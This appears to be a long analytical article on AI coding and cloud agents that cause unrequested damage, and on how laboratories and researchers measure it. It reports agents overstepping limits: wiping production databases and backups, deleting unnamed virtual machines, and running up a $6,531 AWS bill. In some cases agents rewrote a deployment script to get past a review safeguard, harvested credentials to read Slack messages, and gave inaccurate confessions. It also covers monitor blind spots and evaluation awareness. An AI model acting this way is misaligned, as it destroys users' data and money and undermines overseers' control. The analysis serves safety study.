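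The two sides also disagree about the scale of the event. Amazon calls it brief but gives no duration, while the reported figure is 13 hours. Amazon later required a second person's review for access to production. According to The Decoder, this is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, but such a review also catches human mistakes, so the new requirement doesn't support either account over the other.

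Accounts also differ on a second outage, which Amazon employees linked to another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, which carries the Reuters report, places both outages in December. Amazon first said the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if only an internal system failed.

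Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The documents describe a wider run of problems, so they cannot show what went wrong with Cost Explorer, but they suggest that some people inside Amazon saw a link to AI that the company publicly rejects.

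### An old list and a missing database

Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, a blog post from a company that sells database tools, mentions two more cases. In one, an agent responded to a warning about a database's structure by dropping 87 tables. In the other, Claude Code deleted a database on Amazon's cloud along with its snapshots (saved copies). That database belonged to Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers online courses. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

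Grigorev managed the site's cloud resources with Terraform, a program that builds resources from a written description and records what it has built in a "state file". According to Grigorev, the problem began on a new computer that did not have this file, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates. The agent loaded the old state file from an archive. That file listed the production system, and the agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the file lists.

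Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy of Grigorev's database and restored it after about a day, although headlines described the records as destroyed.

The state file, a creation record that should have made cleanup safer, made the deletion more thorough because it listed everything Terraform had built for the site over the years. The agent needed a list of only what Terraform had built that evening. It reasoned that Terraform should remove the duplicates because Terraform had created them. Grigorev saw the proposed command and let it go ahead because this reasoning sounded sensible.

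### The wrong machines and too many jobs

An agent can delete the wrong things even when the user names specific targets. When GPT-5.6 Sol could not find the three virtual machines (simulated computers) it was meant to delete, it deleted three others instead. It treated permission to delete three particular machines as permission to delete any three. Sol had no authority to delete anything else and should have reported that it could not find the named machines, since someone might already have removed them or the user might have mistyped the names.

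Anthropic found a related error while monitoring its model Claude Mythos Preview. A user asked the model to stop one evaluation job, a program that tests an AI system, and it stopped all of them. Stopping a job need not delete any files, but if the job has not saved its progress, its owner has to run it again from the start.

Both cases come from the laboratories' own records, but they are single examples, and neither says how often a model makes such a substitution.

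Two other losses are harder to explain. In July 2026, users blamed Sol for losses that included Bruno Lemos's production database, but OpenAI's explanation about the HOME variable does not obviously account for a deleted database. An October 2026 report described a lost television edit, but the report does not by itself establish how an agent caused the loss.

### Why a confession is not an explanation

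After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied with a list of the rules it had broken, including "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane presented the reply as a written confession, and it helped make the story famous. Replit's agent similarly called its own deletion of data "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked.

These statements are poor evidence of what caused the deletions, because the model generates them afterwards. By then the conversation contains the rules, the command, the bad result and a question from an upset user that assumes the agent was at fault. The model is likely to continue such a conversation with an apology that lists the broken rules, whatever caused the command. Live Science adds that agents can tell users what they want to hear.

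In the Replit case, unusually, part of the agent's testimony could be checked. The agent said it had panicked and had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin restored the data with a rollback. There is no reason to trust what the agent said about its inner state more than what it said about the backups.

The PocketOS agent's confession also has weaknesses. The agent described the deletion as irreversible, but Railway reversed it. One of the rules it admitted breaking, as Crane quotes it, forbade destructive Git commands that the user had not requested. Read literally, that rule did not apply, because a call to a storage provider is not a Git command.

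We can confirm from the log that the agent called `volumeDelete` without being asked, but not that it "guessed" the volume belonged only to staging. That explanation is plausible because the task was in staging, but testing it would require putting the same model in the same situation many times, showing it the name of the environment in half of the trials, and comparing how often it deleted the volume.

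### Causes the losses share

Four conditions recur across these cases. The agent was mistaken about its target, its credentials allowed more than the task required, the interface carried out the deletion immediately, and the deletion also removed the backups.

| Case | Wrong belief about the target | Credential wider than the task | Immediate deletion | Backups affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | probably | yes | yes | yes |
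| Replit | unclear | yes | yes | no |
| Cost Explorer | unclear | yes | apparently | not reported |
| DataTalks.Club | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sol's virtual machines | unclear | yes | yes | uncommitted work probably had none |

Every row of the table includes a wide credential, partly because an agent cannot delete something its credential does not reach. The credential therefore does little to explain why an agent chose to delete the wrong thing. Narrowing credentials is still an obvious intervention, because it limits what an agent can delete even when nobody knows what the agent believed.

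Mistakes about what a command would affect had ordinary causes. Railway's interface identified a volume by a string of characters, and Grigorev's state file was out of date. SaaStr's staff had the same false belief about Replit's databases that their agent may have had. A more careful agent would have checked, but in each case it would have had to look outside the command for the information that could correct the mistake.

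Immediate deletion made more sense when the callers were scripts. Abdelwahab explains that Railway had built its interface for automated programs, which rely on valid requests taking effect. The interface gives the same authority to a request that an agent improvises.

Backups made the largest difference to the outcomes of these incidents. At Replit, the rollback still worked after the deletion, and Lemkin could use it straight away. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club could not use their own recent backups and recovered only because their providers held copies that neither the customer nor the agent could reach.

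## Leftover resources, runaway spending and used-up quotas

Leftover resources are less well documented than deletions because they don't break anything that worked before the task. A forgotten server can run until somebody reads the bill, whereas customers notice a deleted database within minutes. The cases that become public are mostly the expensive ones, but cheap leftovers can also be harmful. A forgotten copy of a customer database is another place from which the records can leak, and probably nobody is installing security updates on it.

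### How leftovers arise

Agents usually clean up at the end of a task, so if the task ends early, the cleanup doesn't happen. In the migration example, if the harness had crashed just after the agent copied the staging database, the copy would have remained, and an agent that took over in a new session might not have known about it.

This can also happen without a crash during a long task, because the harness may drop a test server's identifier when it condenses the history. Subagents make the problem worse. A subagent may return only a summary of its work, so the main agent has no record of the temporary files and background processes the subagent created.

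Retries can create duplicate resources. Suppose an agent requests a server and the provider creates it, but the reply gets lost. The agent sees an error and asks again. Two servers are now running, and the agent has the identifier of only one. The duplicates at DataTalks.Club also came from a missing record.

An agent can leave an ongoing charge behind even when it does its task correctly. Suppose a user asks for a demonstration website, and the agent builds it, reports the address and stops. Neither of them has said when the site should close. A before-and-after comparison would list the site as a requested result, but six months later the user may still be paying every month for a site nobody visits.

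### The agent that tried to scan DN42

The best-known case of runaway spending took place in May 2026 on DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the techniques that connect the internet's large networks. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the agent's first message, posted on 9 May. The agent wanted to join "in order to create an index of the network". Its user had given it until the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Its instructions prevented it from writing code in Git repositories, so it asked DN42's volunteers to complete the registration for it. They told it to read the guide and then ask its owner for permission.

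The owner agreed. The agent then submitted a request to join, with a plan to scan every address in the fd00::/8 block once an hour. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) lists the equipment the agent chose: five m8g.12xlarge servers, plus load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand). Each m8g.12xlarge server has 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second network connection.

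No number of servers could have carried out this plan. The block contains 2^120 addresses, or about 72 quadrillion standard subnets of 2^64 addresses each. One DN42 participant estimated that scanning a single subnet at 100 gigabits per second would take around a thousand years. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, reports this estimate and adds that the scan would have overwhelmed DN42 members' connections, which run at 1 gigabit per second or less. A sensible index would presumably have covered only the addresses that members use. According to InfoQ, community members thought a server costing $5 a month could have handled the work.

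The agent rented the servers while its request was still under discussion. It repeatedly urged the volunteers to hurry because the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". It could have shut them down and restarted them once it was admitted.

InfoQ reports that the agent also duplicated its resources by applying its CloudFormation template repeatedly. CloudFormation, an AWS tool, builds a group of resources, called a stack, from a written template. Applying a template to an existing stack normally updates that stack, so the agent presumably created a new one each time.

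About a day later, the operator found a charge of $6,531.30 on their card and stopped the agent. They asked DN42's members for donations to cover it, and the members refused. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

The agent's plan and behaviour are well documented because it posted in public. The evidence for the bill is weaker because the figure comes from an anonymous operator who was asking for money. At least one reader wondered whether the whole incident was performance art.

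If the account is accurate, the agent followed the rule about repositories and got permission before writing to one. It apparently had no similar rule about renting servers, even though volunteers can close an unwanted registration request far more easily than an operator can get money back from a cloud provider.

An earlier agent may also have left an unused entry in DN42's shared registry, if the volunteers accepted its registration. Lan Tian mentions that this agent submitted the registration correctly about two months before, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing table.

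### Where the money could have gone

Published prices help show how much of the bill came from the five servers. Vantage's *m8g.large* price listing gives $0.08976 an hour for a server of the same family with 2 virtual processors. Each of the agent's servers had 24 times as many, which suggests a price of about $2.15 an hour. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* supports this estimate, listing a server four times as large at $8.617 an hour, a quarter of which is also about $2.15.

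| Servers running for 24 hours | Cost | Share of the $6,531.30 bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5, as in the agent's plan | $259 | 4% |
| 30, a number one DN42 member mentioned | $1,551 | 24% |
| about 126 | $6,531 | 100% |

The planned servers therefore account for only a small part of the bill. Duplicated stacks would explain more of it, but for servers alone to account for the full amount, about 25 copies of the original five would have had to run all day. The member who mentioned 30 servers may not have counted them. Prices also differ between AWS regions, and nobody has published the region or an itemised bill.

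Load balancers, Lambda functions and outgoing data would have added to the total. By Lan Tian's account, once DN42's members decided that the agent was malicious, they tacitly agreed to waste its paid model usage and its AWS resources, including outgoing traffic. Some of the bill may therefore reflect deliberate provocation as well as the agent's own choices.

At the same prices, five such servers cost about $10.77 an hour. If an agent left them running and nobody noticed for a month, they would cost about $7,860, more than the original DN42 bill.

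### Why billing alerts come too late

A cloud customer can set a budget and ask for an email when spending passes it. But the provider can send the email only after it has measured the use, priced it and passed the result to the budgeting tool. AWS says it updates the billing data behind its budgets at least once a day and refreshes the budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Customers who use a separate cost tool may wait longer. Broadcom's *AWS cost data 48 hours behind* says the latest full day of costs in its CloudHealth product is two days old.

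If the DN42 agent spent its $6,531.30 evenly over 24 hours, or about $272 an hour, it would have passed a $50 budget after 11 minutes. By the time an alert arrived eight hours later, the agent would have spent about $2,200. An alert that took a day would have arrived after it had spent the full amount. The delay matters much less at ordinary spending rates. If the agent had run only its five planned servers, it would have spent about $90 in the same eight hours.

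InfoQ describes a faster loss, in which attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency and ran up $14,000 in a day by using Claude models through its AWS account. The agency's AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Although the cause was theft rather than a careless agent, the agency had the same problem of noticing the spending in time.

Some of the delay is a design choice. Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025) says that the data-storage company's customers can have their budgets refreshed every hour, but this uses more computing time and so costs more. An hourly refresh would have limited the loss in the DN42 case to a few hundred dollars if someone had read the alert or a program had acted on it.

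Faster billing data only helps if someone looks at it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on a coding project using Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is roughly $12,000 a day. A one-day billing delay can't explain why it went unnoticed for so long, so the more likely problem is that no one person was responsible for checking the cost.

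### Caps that refuse, and caps that switch off

A cap stops the spending, unlike an alert, which only notifies someone. Caps on model usage are fairly simple because the provider can refuse the next request. A cap on a whole cloud account is harder to design because existing resources keep costing money. The provider can switch off servers, but it would have to delete the data on a storage volume to stop the charge for it.

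A spending cap that relies on billing data can also fail when that data is wrong. *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* (Toohey, 2026) describes a fault on 17 July 2026 that showed a running bill of $2.5 billion to a customer who normally paid about five cents a month, and false charges to other customers. A program that shut everything down when the budget ran out would have taken working services offline for no reason.

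A safer approach is to limit what an agent can create. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own AWS account, with a rule that refuses requests for expensive server types. That rule would have blocked the DN42 agent's first request before it cost anything. The number of servers needs a limit too, because an agent in a loop can rent many small ones. At Vantage's price, about 3,000 of the smaller m8g.large servers would have cost as much per hour as the DN42 agent did.

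Teams can also watch for new resources instead of waiting for the charge. A request to start a server appears in AWS's activity log within minutes, while the cost may take a day to show up. An alert on that log could have reached the DN42 operator before the agent had spent $50. But a team whose agents start servers all day would get many such alerts, and people tend to ignore frequent alerts, so the alert works best if it covers only large servers or an unusual number of them.

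### Using up what colleagues need

A large bill falls mainly on the account's owner, but an exhausted quota can stop the work of everyone who shares it. For example, suppose a team has 3,000 build minutes a month, and each push to the repository starts a 12-minute build. An agent that can't get a test to pass pushes a small correction every 15 minutes. After 250 pushes, or about two and a half days, it has used the whole month's allowance. If it starts on a Friday evening, the rest of the team may find on Monday that their builds won't run.

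Rate limits run out faster but also recover faster. If a team may send 1,000 requests a minute and an agent starts 20 subagents that each check a job's status once a second, the subagents alone send 1,200 requests a minute. The provider then refuses some requests from everyone on the team. Programs that retry immediately keep the team at its limit, so well-designed programs wait longer after each failure.

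In a blog post, *An Expensive Little Snafu*, the programmer artlu describes asking an agent harness to process one large text file. The request never succeeded, so artlu found another method, but the harness kept retrying in the background. Each day it used up the daily credits in about half an hour, then switched to a paid service for the remaining 23.5 hours. This went on for about a week and cost a couple of hundred dollars.

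This is one person's report about their own credits. On a shared account, colleagues would have had half an hour of credits a day. A backup can also hide a fault. artlu had set up the paid service to avoid interruptions. Without it, the harness would have run out of credits every morning, and artlu would probably have noticed on the first day.

Idle resources can also deprive colleagues when the organisation has a fixed supply. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* links the company's campaign against little-used servers to AI agents' growing demand for processors. An agent that leaves a forgotten server running in such a pool keeps it from whoever is waiting for one, even if nobody is billed for it.

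### Leftovers in code

Old code can also stay in a repository after it is no longer needed. An agent that replaces a function may leave the previous version beside it, and later programmers have to work out which one the program uses. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents remove such code.

The researchers took the current versions of 34 popular Python projects and put back code that the projects' own programmers had deleted. They kept only the cases in which this made at least one previously passing test file fail, which left 200 tasks. On average, the correct solution deletes 257 lines spread over 16 files. The agent has an hour to remove the obsolete code and get everything working again, and it can't see the final tests.

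Seven models attempted the tasks. A task counted as solved if every test file passed afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 23% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21.5%, and the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 1%. About 62% of DeepSeek's unsolved attempts ran into the one-hour limit. Astra submitted an answer in every task it failed, so the time limit doesn't explain its failures.

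The agents made two opposite errors. In a project called Jedi, DeepSeek kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and wrote a new method to go with it. In another project, explainshell, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current program still needed. Kimi then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone, so the test passed even though the deletion was a mistake.

Deleting too much was fairly common. In 113 of the tasks, some test files passed at the outset, so it was possible to see whether an agent broke them. The seven models did so in 115 of 791 attempts, or about one in seven. In 72 of those 115, the agent also repaired something, so checking only the original fault could easily have made the attempt look successful.

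The researchers also measured deletion coverage, the share of obsolete lines that the agent removed. If 250 lines are obsolete and the agent deletes 200, its coverage is 80%. Coverage does not fall if the agent also deletes needed lines, so it has to be read alongside the tests. Astra averaged 76%.

A further experiment on 40 of the tasks gives more direct evidence about why leftovers persist. The researchers replaced the instruction to clean up obsolete code with a general request to repair the program.

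| Model | Coverage when asked to clean up | Coverage when asked to repair | Tasks solved, clean up / repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 15% / 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 20% / 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 10% / 5% |

All three models removed at most about half as much obsolete code when nobody mentioned cleanup. Sol solved the same number of tasks either way, so a benchmark that counted only passing tests would have scored both sets of its work equally, despite the extra code left behind. For the other two models, the number solved differed by only two to four of the 40 tasks, but the share of obsolete code removed fell sharply for all three.

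RepoClean measures how well agents recognise old code rather than how much they leave behind themselves. People wrote and deleted most of this code during normal development, and Yuan and colleagues put it back. RepoClean also doesn't cover stray branches, files or processes. Its results show how hard cleanup is without a record, because Yuan and colleagues removed each project's Git history and gave all its files the same date, so the agents had to infer from the code alone what was obsolete. In ordinary work an agent can consult the history, and it should do better at removing code it wrote itself an hour earlier.

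### Finding what an agent left behind

An orphaned resource still exists, but nobody is looking after it. The obvious way to find orphans is to look for resources that seem unused. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) offers an agent that scans an AWS account for idle resources, unlabelled resources and missing budget alerts, then writes commands for removing the waste.

Idleness, however, is weak evidence that a resource is unneeded. A standby database does nothing until the main one fails, and a server that prepares the yearly accounts may be idle for eleven months. An agent that deletes whatever looks idle could cause the kind of loss that often follows a vague cleanup request. It would do better to use the scan to draw up a list of questions for the owners.

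Ownership tags make it possible to find the owners. A tag is a short label attached to a cloud resource, and a useful set might be:

```
owner   = ana
task    = migration-trial-0412
expires = 2026-12-06 18:00 UTC
```

The task tag matters because "owner = ana" alone would also match Ana's permanent servers. Tags work best when the account is set to block the creation of anything untagged, since an agent that forgets to delete a server may also have forgotten to tag it. A tag can still be wrong if an agent copies a template and leaves the previous owner's name in it.

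An expiry time deals with resources that nobody comes back for. A separate program checks the tags every hour or so and removes whatever has expired. It has to run outside the agent, because an agent that has crashed can't clean up after itself. The expiry time is hard to choose, because it destroys work in progress if it's too short and wastes money if it's too long. One solution is a lease, in which the agent extends the expiry time every few minutes while it still needs the resource, so the resource expires soon after the agent stops. Switching off a resource that holds data some days before deleting it gives people time to object.

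The most exact method is to compare an inventory of what exists with the agent's creation record.

| In the creation record? | In the inventory? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a leftover, unless the user asked for it |
| yes | no | already removed, or the inventory is incomplete |
| no | yes | someone else's, or something the agent failed to record |

The agent has good grounds for deleting only items in the first row. In the migration example, that row would contain the three leftovers and the requested branch "migration-fix", which should stay. The branch "invoices" would fall in the third row, so the agent should leave it alone.

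The inventory has to cover every place where the agent could have created something. AWS runs servers in separate regions, so a list from one region will miss a server in another. On a developer's machine, the inventory should include branches, worktrees, running processes and temporary folders outside the project. `git worktree list` shows worktrees that a search of the project folder could miss.

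A provider's activity log can fill gaps in the creation record. If the agent has its own credential, the log shows which resources it requested, including any duplicate whose identifier it never received. If it uses a person's credential, the agent's and the person's requests appear in the log under the same account, and someone has to separate them by time or from memory.

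## How often agents damage what they were not asked to touch

Estimating how often agents cause damage requires both the number of tasks that went wrong and the total number of tasks. News reports cover only some of the tasks that went wrong and don't give the total. If newspapers report ten deleted databases in a year, agents may have completed ten thousand database tasks that year or ten billion.

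### What a list of incidents can show

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents dating from September 2023 to May 2026, collected from incident databases, the security press, research and online forums. A Claude model sorted the records, and Halamish and Tokarev then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases that mattered to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system did the damage without any outside attacker.

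Even if all 188 reported incidents are genuine, the list doesn't show what share of agents' tasks led to one, because that depends on how many tasks they completed in that period. The share would be about one in 5,300 if they completed a million tasks and one in 5.3 million if they completed a billion.

The 188 cases are also a selective sample, because people are more likely to publicize a wiped production database than a lost afternoon of edits, which they rarely mention outside their team. Halamish and Tokarev think that data loss and poor access controls are heavily under-reported, since a company can repair the damage quietly or may never notice it.

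The list contains only 27 cases from January to November 2025, but the number rises steeply from December. This trend is hard to interpret because, as the researchers point out, coding agents were spreading quickly at the time. If twice as many people use agents, incidents will roughly double even if each agent is no more likely to cause damage than before.

The largest category is deletion, with 65 cases, but the categories add up to 218 cases rather than 188, with no explanation of the difference. They also include stranded robotaxis and bad financial trades. The account of PocketOS describes some data as permanently lost, although Railway recovered it.

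Both researchers published the count through Cyera, which sells security products. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series about the problem that its new product, Agent Guardian, is meant to solve, so the company has a commercial reason to present the problem as large. That doesn't make the cases false, and several link to public bug reports, but it's another reason not to treat 188 as a measurement of risk.

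### Replaying past work with a new model

A better approach is to take a known number of tasks and count the failures. OpenAI does this before releasing a model by means of deployment simulation, a test that replays real past tasks with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
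2. The new model continues from that point with its own response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model grades every response for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations and check the forecast.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated responses, the forecast is 0.02%. If it later flags 30 of 100,000 real ones, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

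The second step is harder with agents because a single response may involve hundreds of tool calls. If an unreleased model made those calls on live systems, it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate the tools. The simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It can also actually run some commands inside the copy.

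To test how convincing the simulation was, they showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the model would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of pairs when the simulation had none of the extra material, and in 49.5% when it had all of it.

The forecasts have a mixed record. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for ChatGPT conversations, with much larger errors in some categories. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Over all 20 categories, the method did no better on average than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. It did better where behaviour changed a lot, which is where forecasts are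 most needed.

Encouragingly, at least one simulation has correctly predicted the direction of a change in how agents behave. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated its use by the company's own staff and found more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that monitoring of the staff's real sessions showed an increase of similar size. The simulation came some weeks before users began reporting deleted home directories, though it did not predict that particular mistake.

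### Astra compared with Sol

OpenAI later repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued from the same points, and a monitor graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4.

| Result on the same 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags of severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
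| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

Sol received one serious flag per about 740 tasks, and Astra one per about 1,600. Neither model received a severity 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

Severity 3 covers anything that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking, switching off monitoring, disguising an action to get past security controls, and uploading private data to an unapproved service. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 34 flags involved deletion, so these figures are not deletion rates.

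None of the four Astra cases it describes did. In one, the user wanted to deploy an unreviewed branch, and Astra rewrote the deployment script so that the safeguard against deploying unreviewed branches would allow it. In another, the user asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol was, even though Astra's total was lower.

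These counts are small enough for chance to affect them. In another sample of the same size, Astra could easily receive anywhere from 24 to 48 flags, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 57 to 92. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but OpenAI's figure of "53% fewer" is less precise than it sounds. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, on 50,319 tasks. It received 42 serious flags, against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

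A more awkward problem is that the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before and between actions. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more cases. This probably matters less for deletions than for subtler faults, because OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can usually recognise a highly destructive action from the commands alone.

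### Workplace tests with traps in them

Deployment simulation mostly samples ordinary work, which gives an agent few chances to cause serious harm. Laboratories also write tasks with many such chances. OpenAI's workplace tests put a model in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task can be completed safely. The tests cover many kinds of harm, unlike OpenAI's separate test of whether a model preserves a user's edits.

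OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, instructions for when the agent must stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default.

| Share of runs with this outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
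| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Destructive actions were fairly rare even for Sol, which took none once it had the policy. Unauthorised transactions were far more common, and an agent that never deletes anything in these tests may still spend money without permission.

A model that scores 0.0% could still have a true rate above zero. How far above depends on the number of runs, which OpenAI does not give alongside these percentages. If a model took no destructive action in 300 runs, for example, its true rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 1%.

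On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added new versions of five alignment tests to the card. In the new version of one of these tests, Sol's rate of trying to get around a blocked command was 7.3%, compared with 5% in the old one. The workplace tests and the deployment simulation were not among the five, so the figures above still apply.

A week later OpenAI added results for "dots", agents running on Astra that stay on permanently and take on successive jobs. In one test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks in the same environment, and its permissions often changed between tasks without anyone telling it. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for moderate overreach, such as editing a shared document. With ten tasks in between, it flagged 19.7%. There were no severe breaches. Most other tests give the agent a single task in a fresh environment,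 so they would miss a problem that grows over a series of tasks.

Anthropic reports rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview on its own destructive-action test. It also resamples past Claude Code transcripts, much as OpenAI replays Codex sessions. In both companies' results, newer models do less damage. However, Anthropic's 0.8% and Sol's 2.9% are not comparable, because each company wrote its own test scenarios and chose its own definition of destructive.

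### An independent test

In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), from universities in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and the United States, tested 13 models from several developers on the same 716 small software projects. They built each project in its own container with files, settings and a Git history. They gave the models a request in each project and recorded every command and its effects.

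The harm in a task can fall into any of eight categories. Only two, destroying data and destroying files, mainly involve deletion. The other six are tampering with code, leaking information, sending data out over the network, installing something that persists, raising permissions, and unauthorised access.

The tasks also differ in where the danger comes from. In some, an attacker has hidden instructions in a file that the agent will read. In others, there is no attacker, but the agent can take a risky shortcut. For example, an agent that needs to free disk space can either move some files safely or run a cleanup that may delete a cache other jobs share. In the remaining tasks, the user's request looks ordinary, but a warning in a comment or settings file shows that it is unsafe.

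| Source of the danger | Tasks | All 13 models | Claude Opus 4.6 (best overall) | DeepSeek-R1 (worst overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden malicious instructions | 289 | 70.1% | 43.7% | 84.3% |
| Tempting shortcut, no attacker | 186 | 68.3% | 60.2% | 75.9% |
| Warning in the project | 241 | 82.5% | 63.1% | 91.9% |
| All tasks | 716 | about 74% | 54.7% | 84.7% |

The percentages are violation rates. Hu and colleagues leave out runs in which the model failed without doing harm or refused when a safe method existed, so that a model can't lower its rate through such runs. When every run is counted, Opus 4.6 did harm in about 47 out of 100, finished safely in 31, refused with good reason in about 8, and failed harmlessly or refused unnecessarily in the other 14 or so.

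The middle row of the table is the most relevant to accidental damage. Models did harm about as often when tempted by a shortcut as when an attacker tried to trick them. The researchers found that the model had misunderstood the task in 47.7% of harmful runs. More capable models weren't reliably safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 got stuck less often than the older DeepSeek-V3 but had a higher violation rate (79.6% against 72.4%), perhaps because it more often got far enough to cause harm.

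Some features of the scoring push the rates up. Recommending an unsafe action can count as a violation even if the model doesn't carry it out. Fixed rules look for harmful commands and changes, then a language model looks for harm they missed. The language model can't remove violations, so a harmless command that matches a rule still counts. The results don't seem to depend much on the harness, though. When the researchers ran 100 of the tasks in three harnesses, the average violation rate stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%.

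The main reason not to apply these results to agents in use now is that the tested models are older. The newest OpenAI model in the test is GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9%. Astra may do much better, judging by its improvement over Sol in OpenAI's tests, but SABER has no result for it.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Opus 4.6 did harm in over half of its SABER runs that counted, while Astra received a serious flag in fewer than one in a thousand simulated tasks. Astra is a newer model, but most of the gap probably comes from the tasks, because every SABER project contains a trap and most everyday work does not.

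Both rates could be true of a single model. Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary task in 1,000 contains a trap like SABER's and the agent falls into 55% of them. It would then do harm in 0.055% of its tasks, which is close to Astra's rate in the simulation. Nobody knows how common such traps are, but a team with messy permissions and shared databases will have more of them.

A trap-filled test is therefore best for comparing models or finding weaknesses, while a replay of ordinary work gives the best estimate of how often agents cause damage. However, a replay can hardly detect rare events. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

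### Models that suspect a test

The results so far apply to real use only if the model would behave the same way there. It might not if it recognises that it may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. It could be more careful than usual because it expects somebody to grade it, or more careless because it thinks the database isn't real.

Handmade tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of sessions from each group of conventional tests. It could hardly tell simulated ChatGPT conversations from real ones, labelling 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

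Simulated coding work is less convincing. In the 54,218-task replay, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of sessions and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the original sessions, which came from several models. A judge comparing Astra's simulated sessions with the originals mistook the simulated one for the real one in 42.6% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

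A rough calculation suggests that Astra's higher awareness of being tested explains little of its lower number of flags. If Astra behaved perfectly in the 9.6% of sessions where it suspected a test, but would otherwise have misbehaved in them at its usual rate, its count without that suspicion would have been about 38 instead of 34. To reach Sol's 73, it would have needed another 39 serious violations in those roughly 5,200 sessions, about twelve times its usual rate. When OpenAI compared the models only on tasks where neither had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags.

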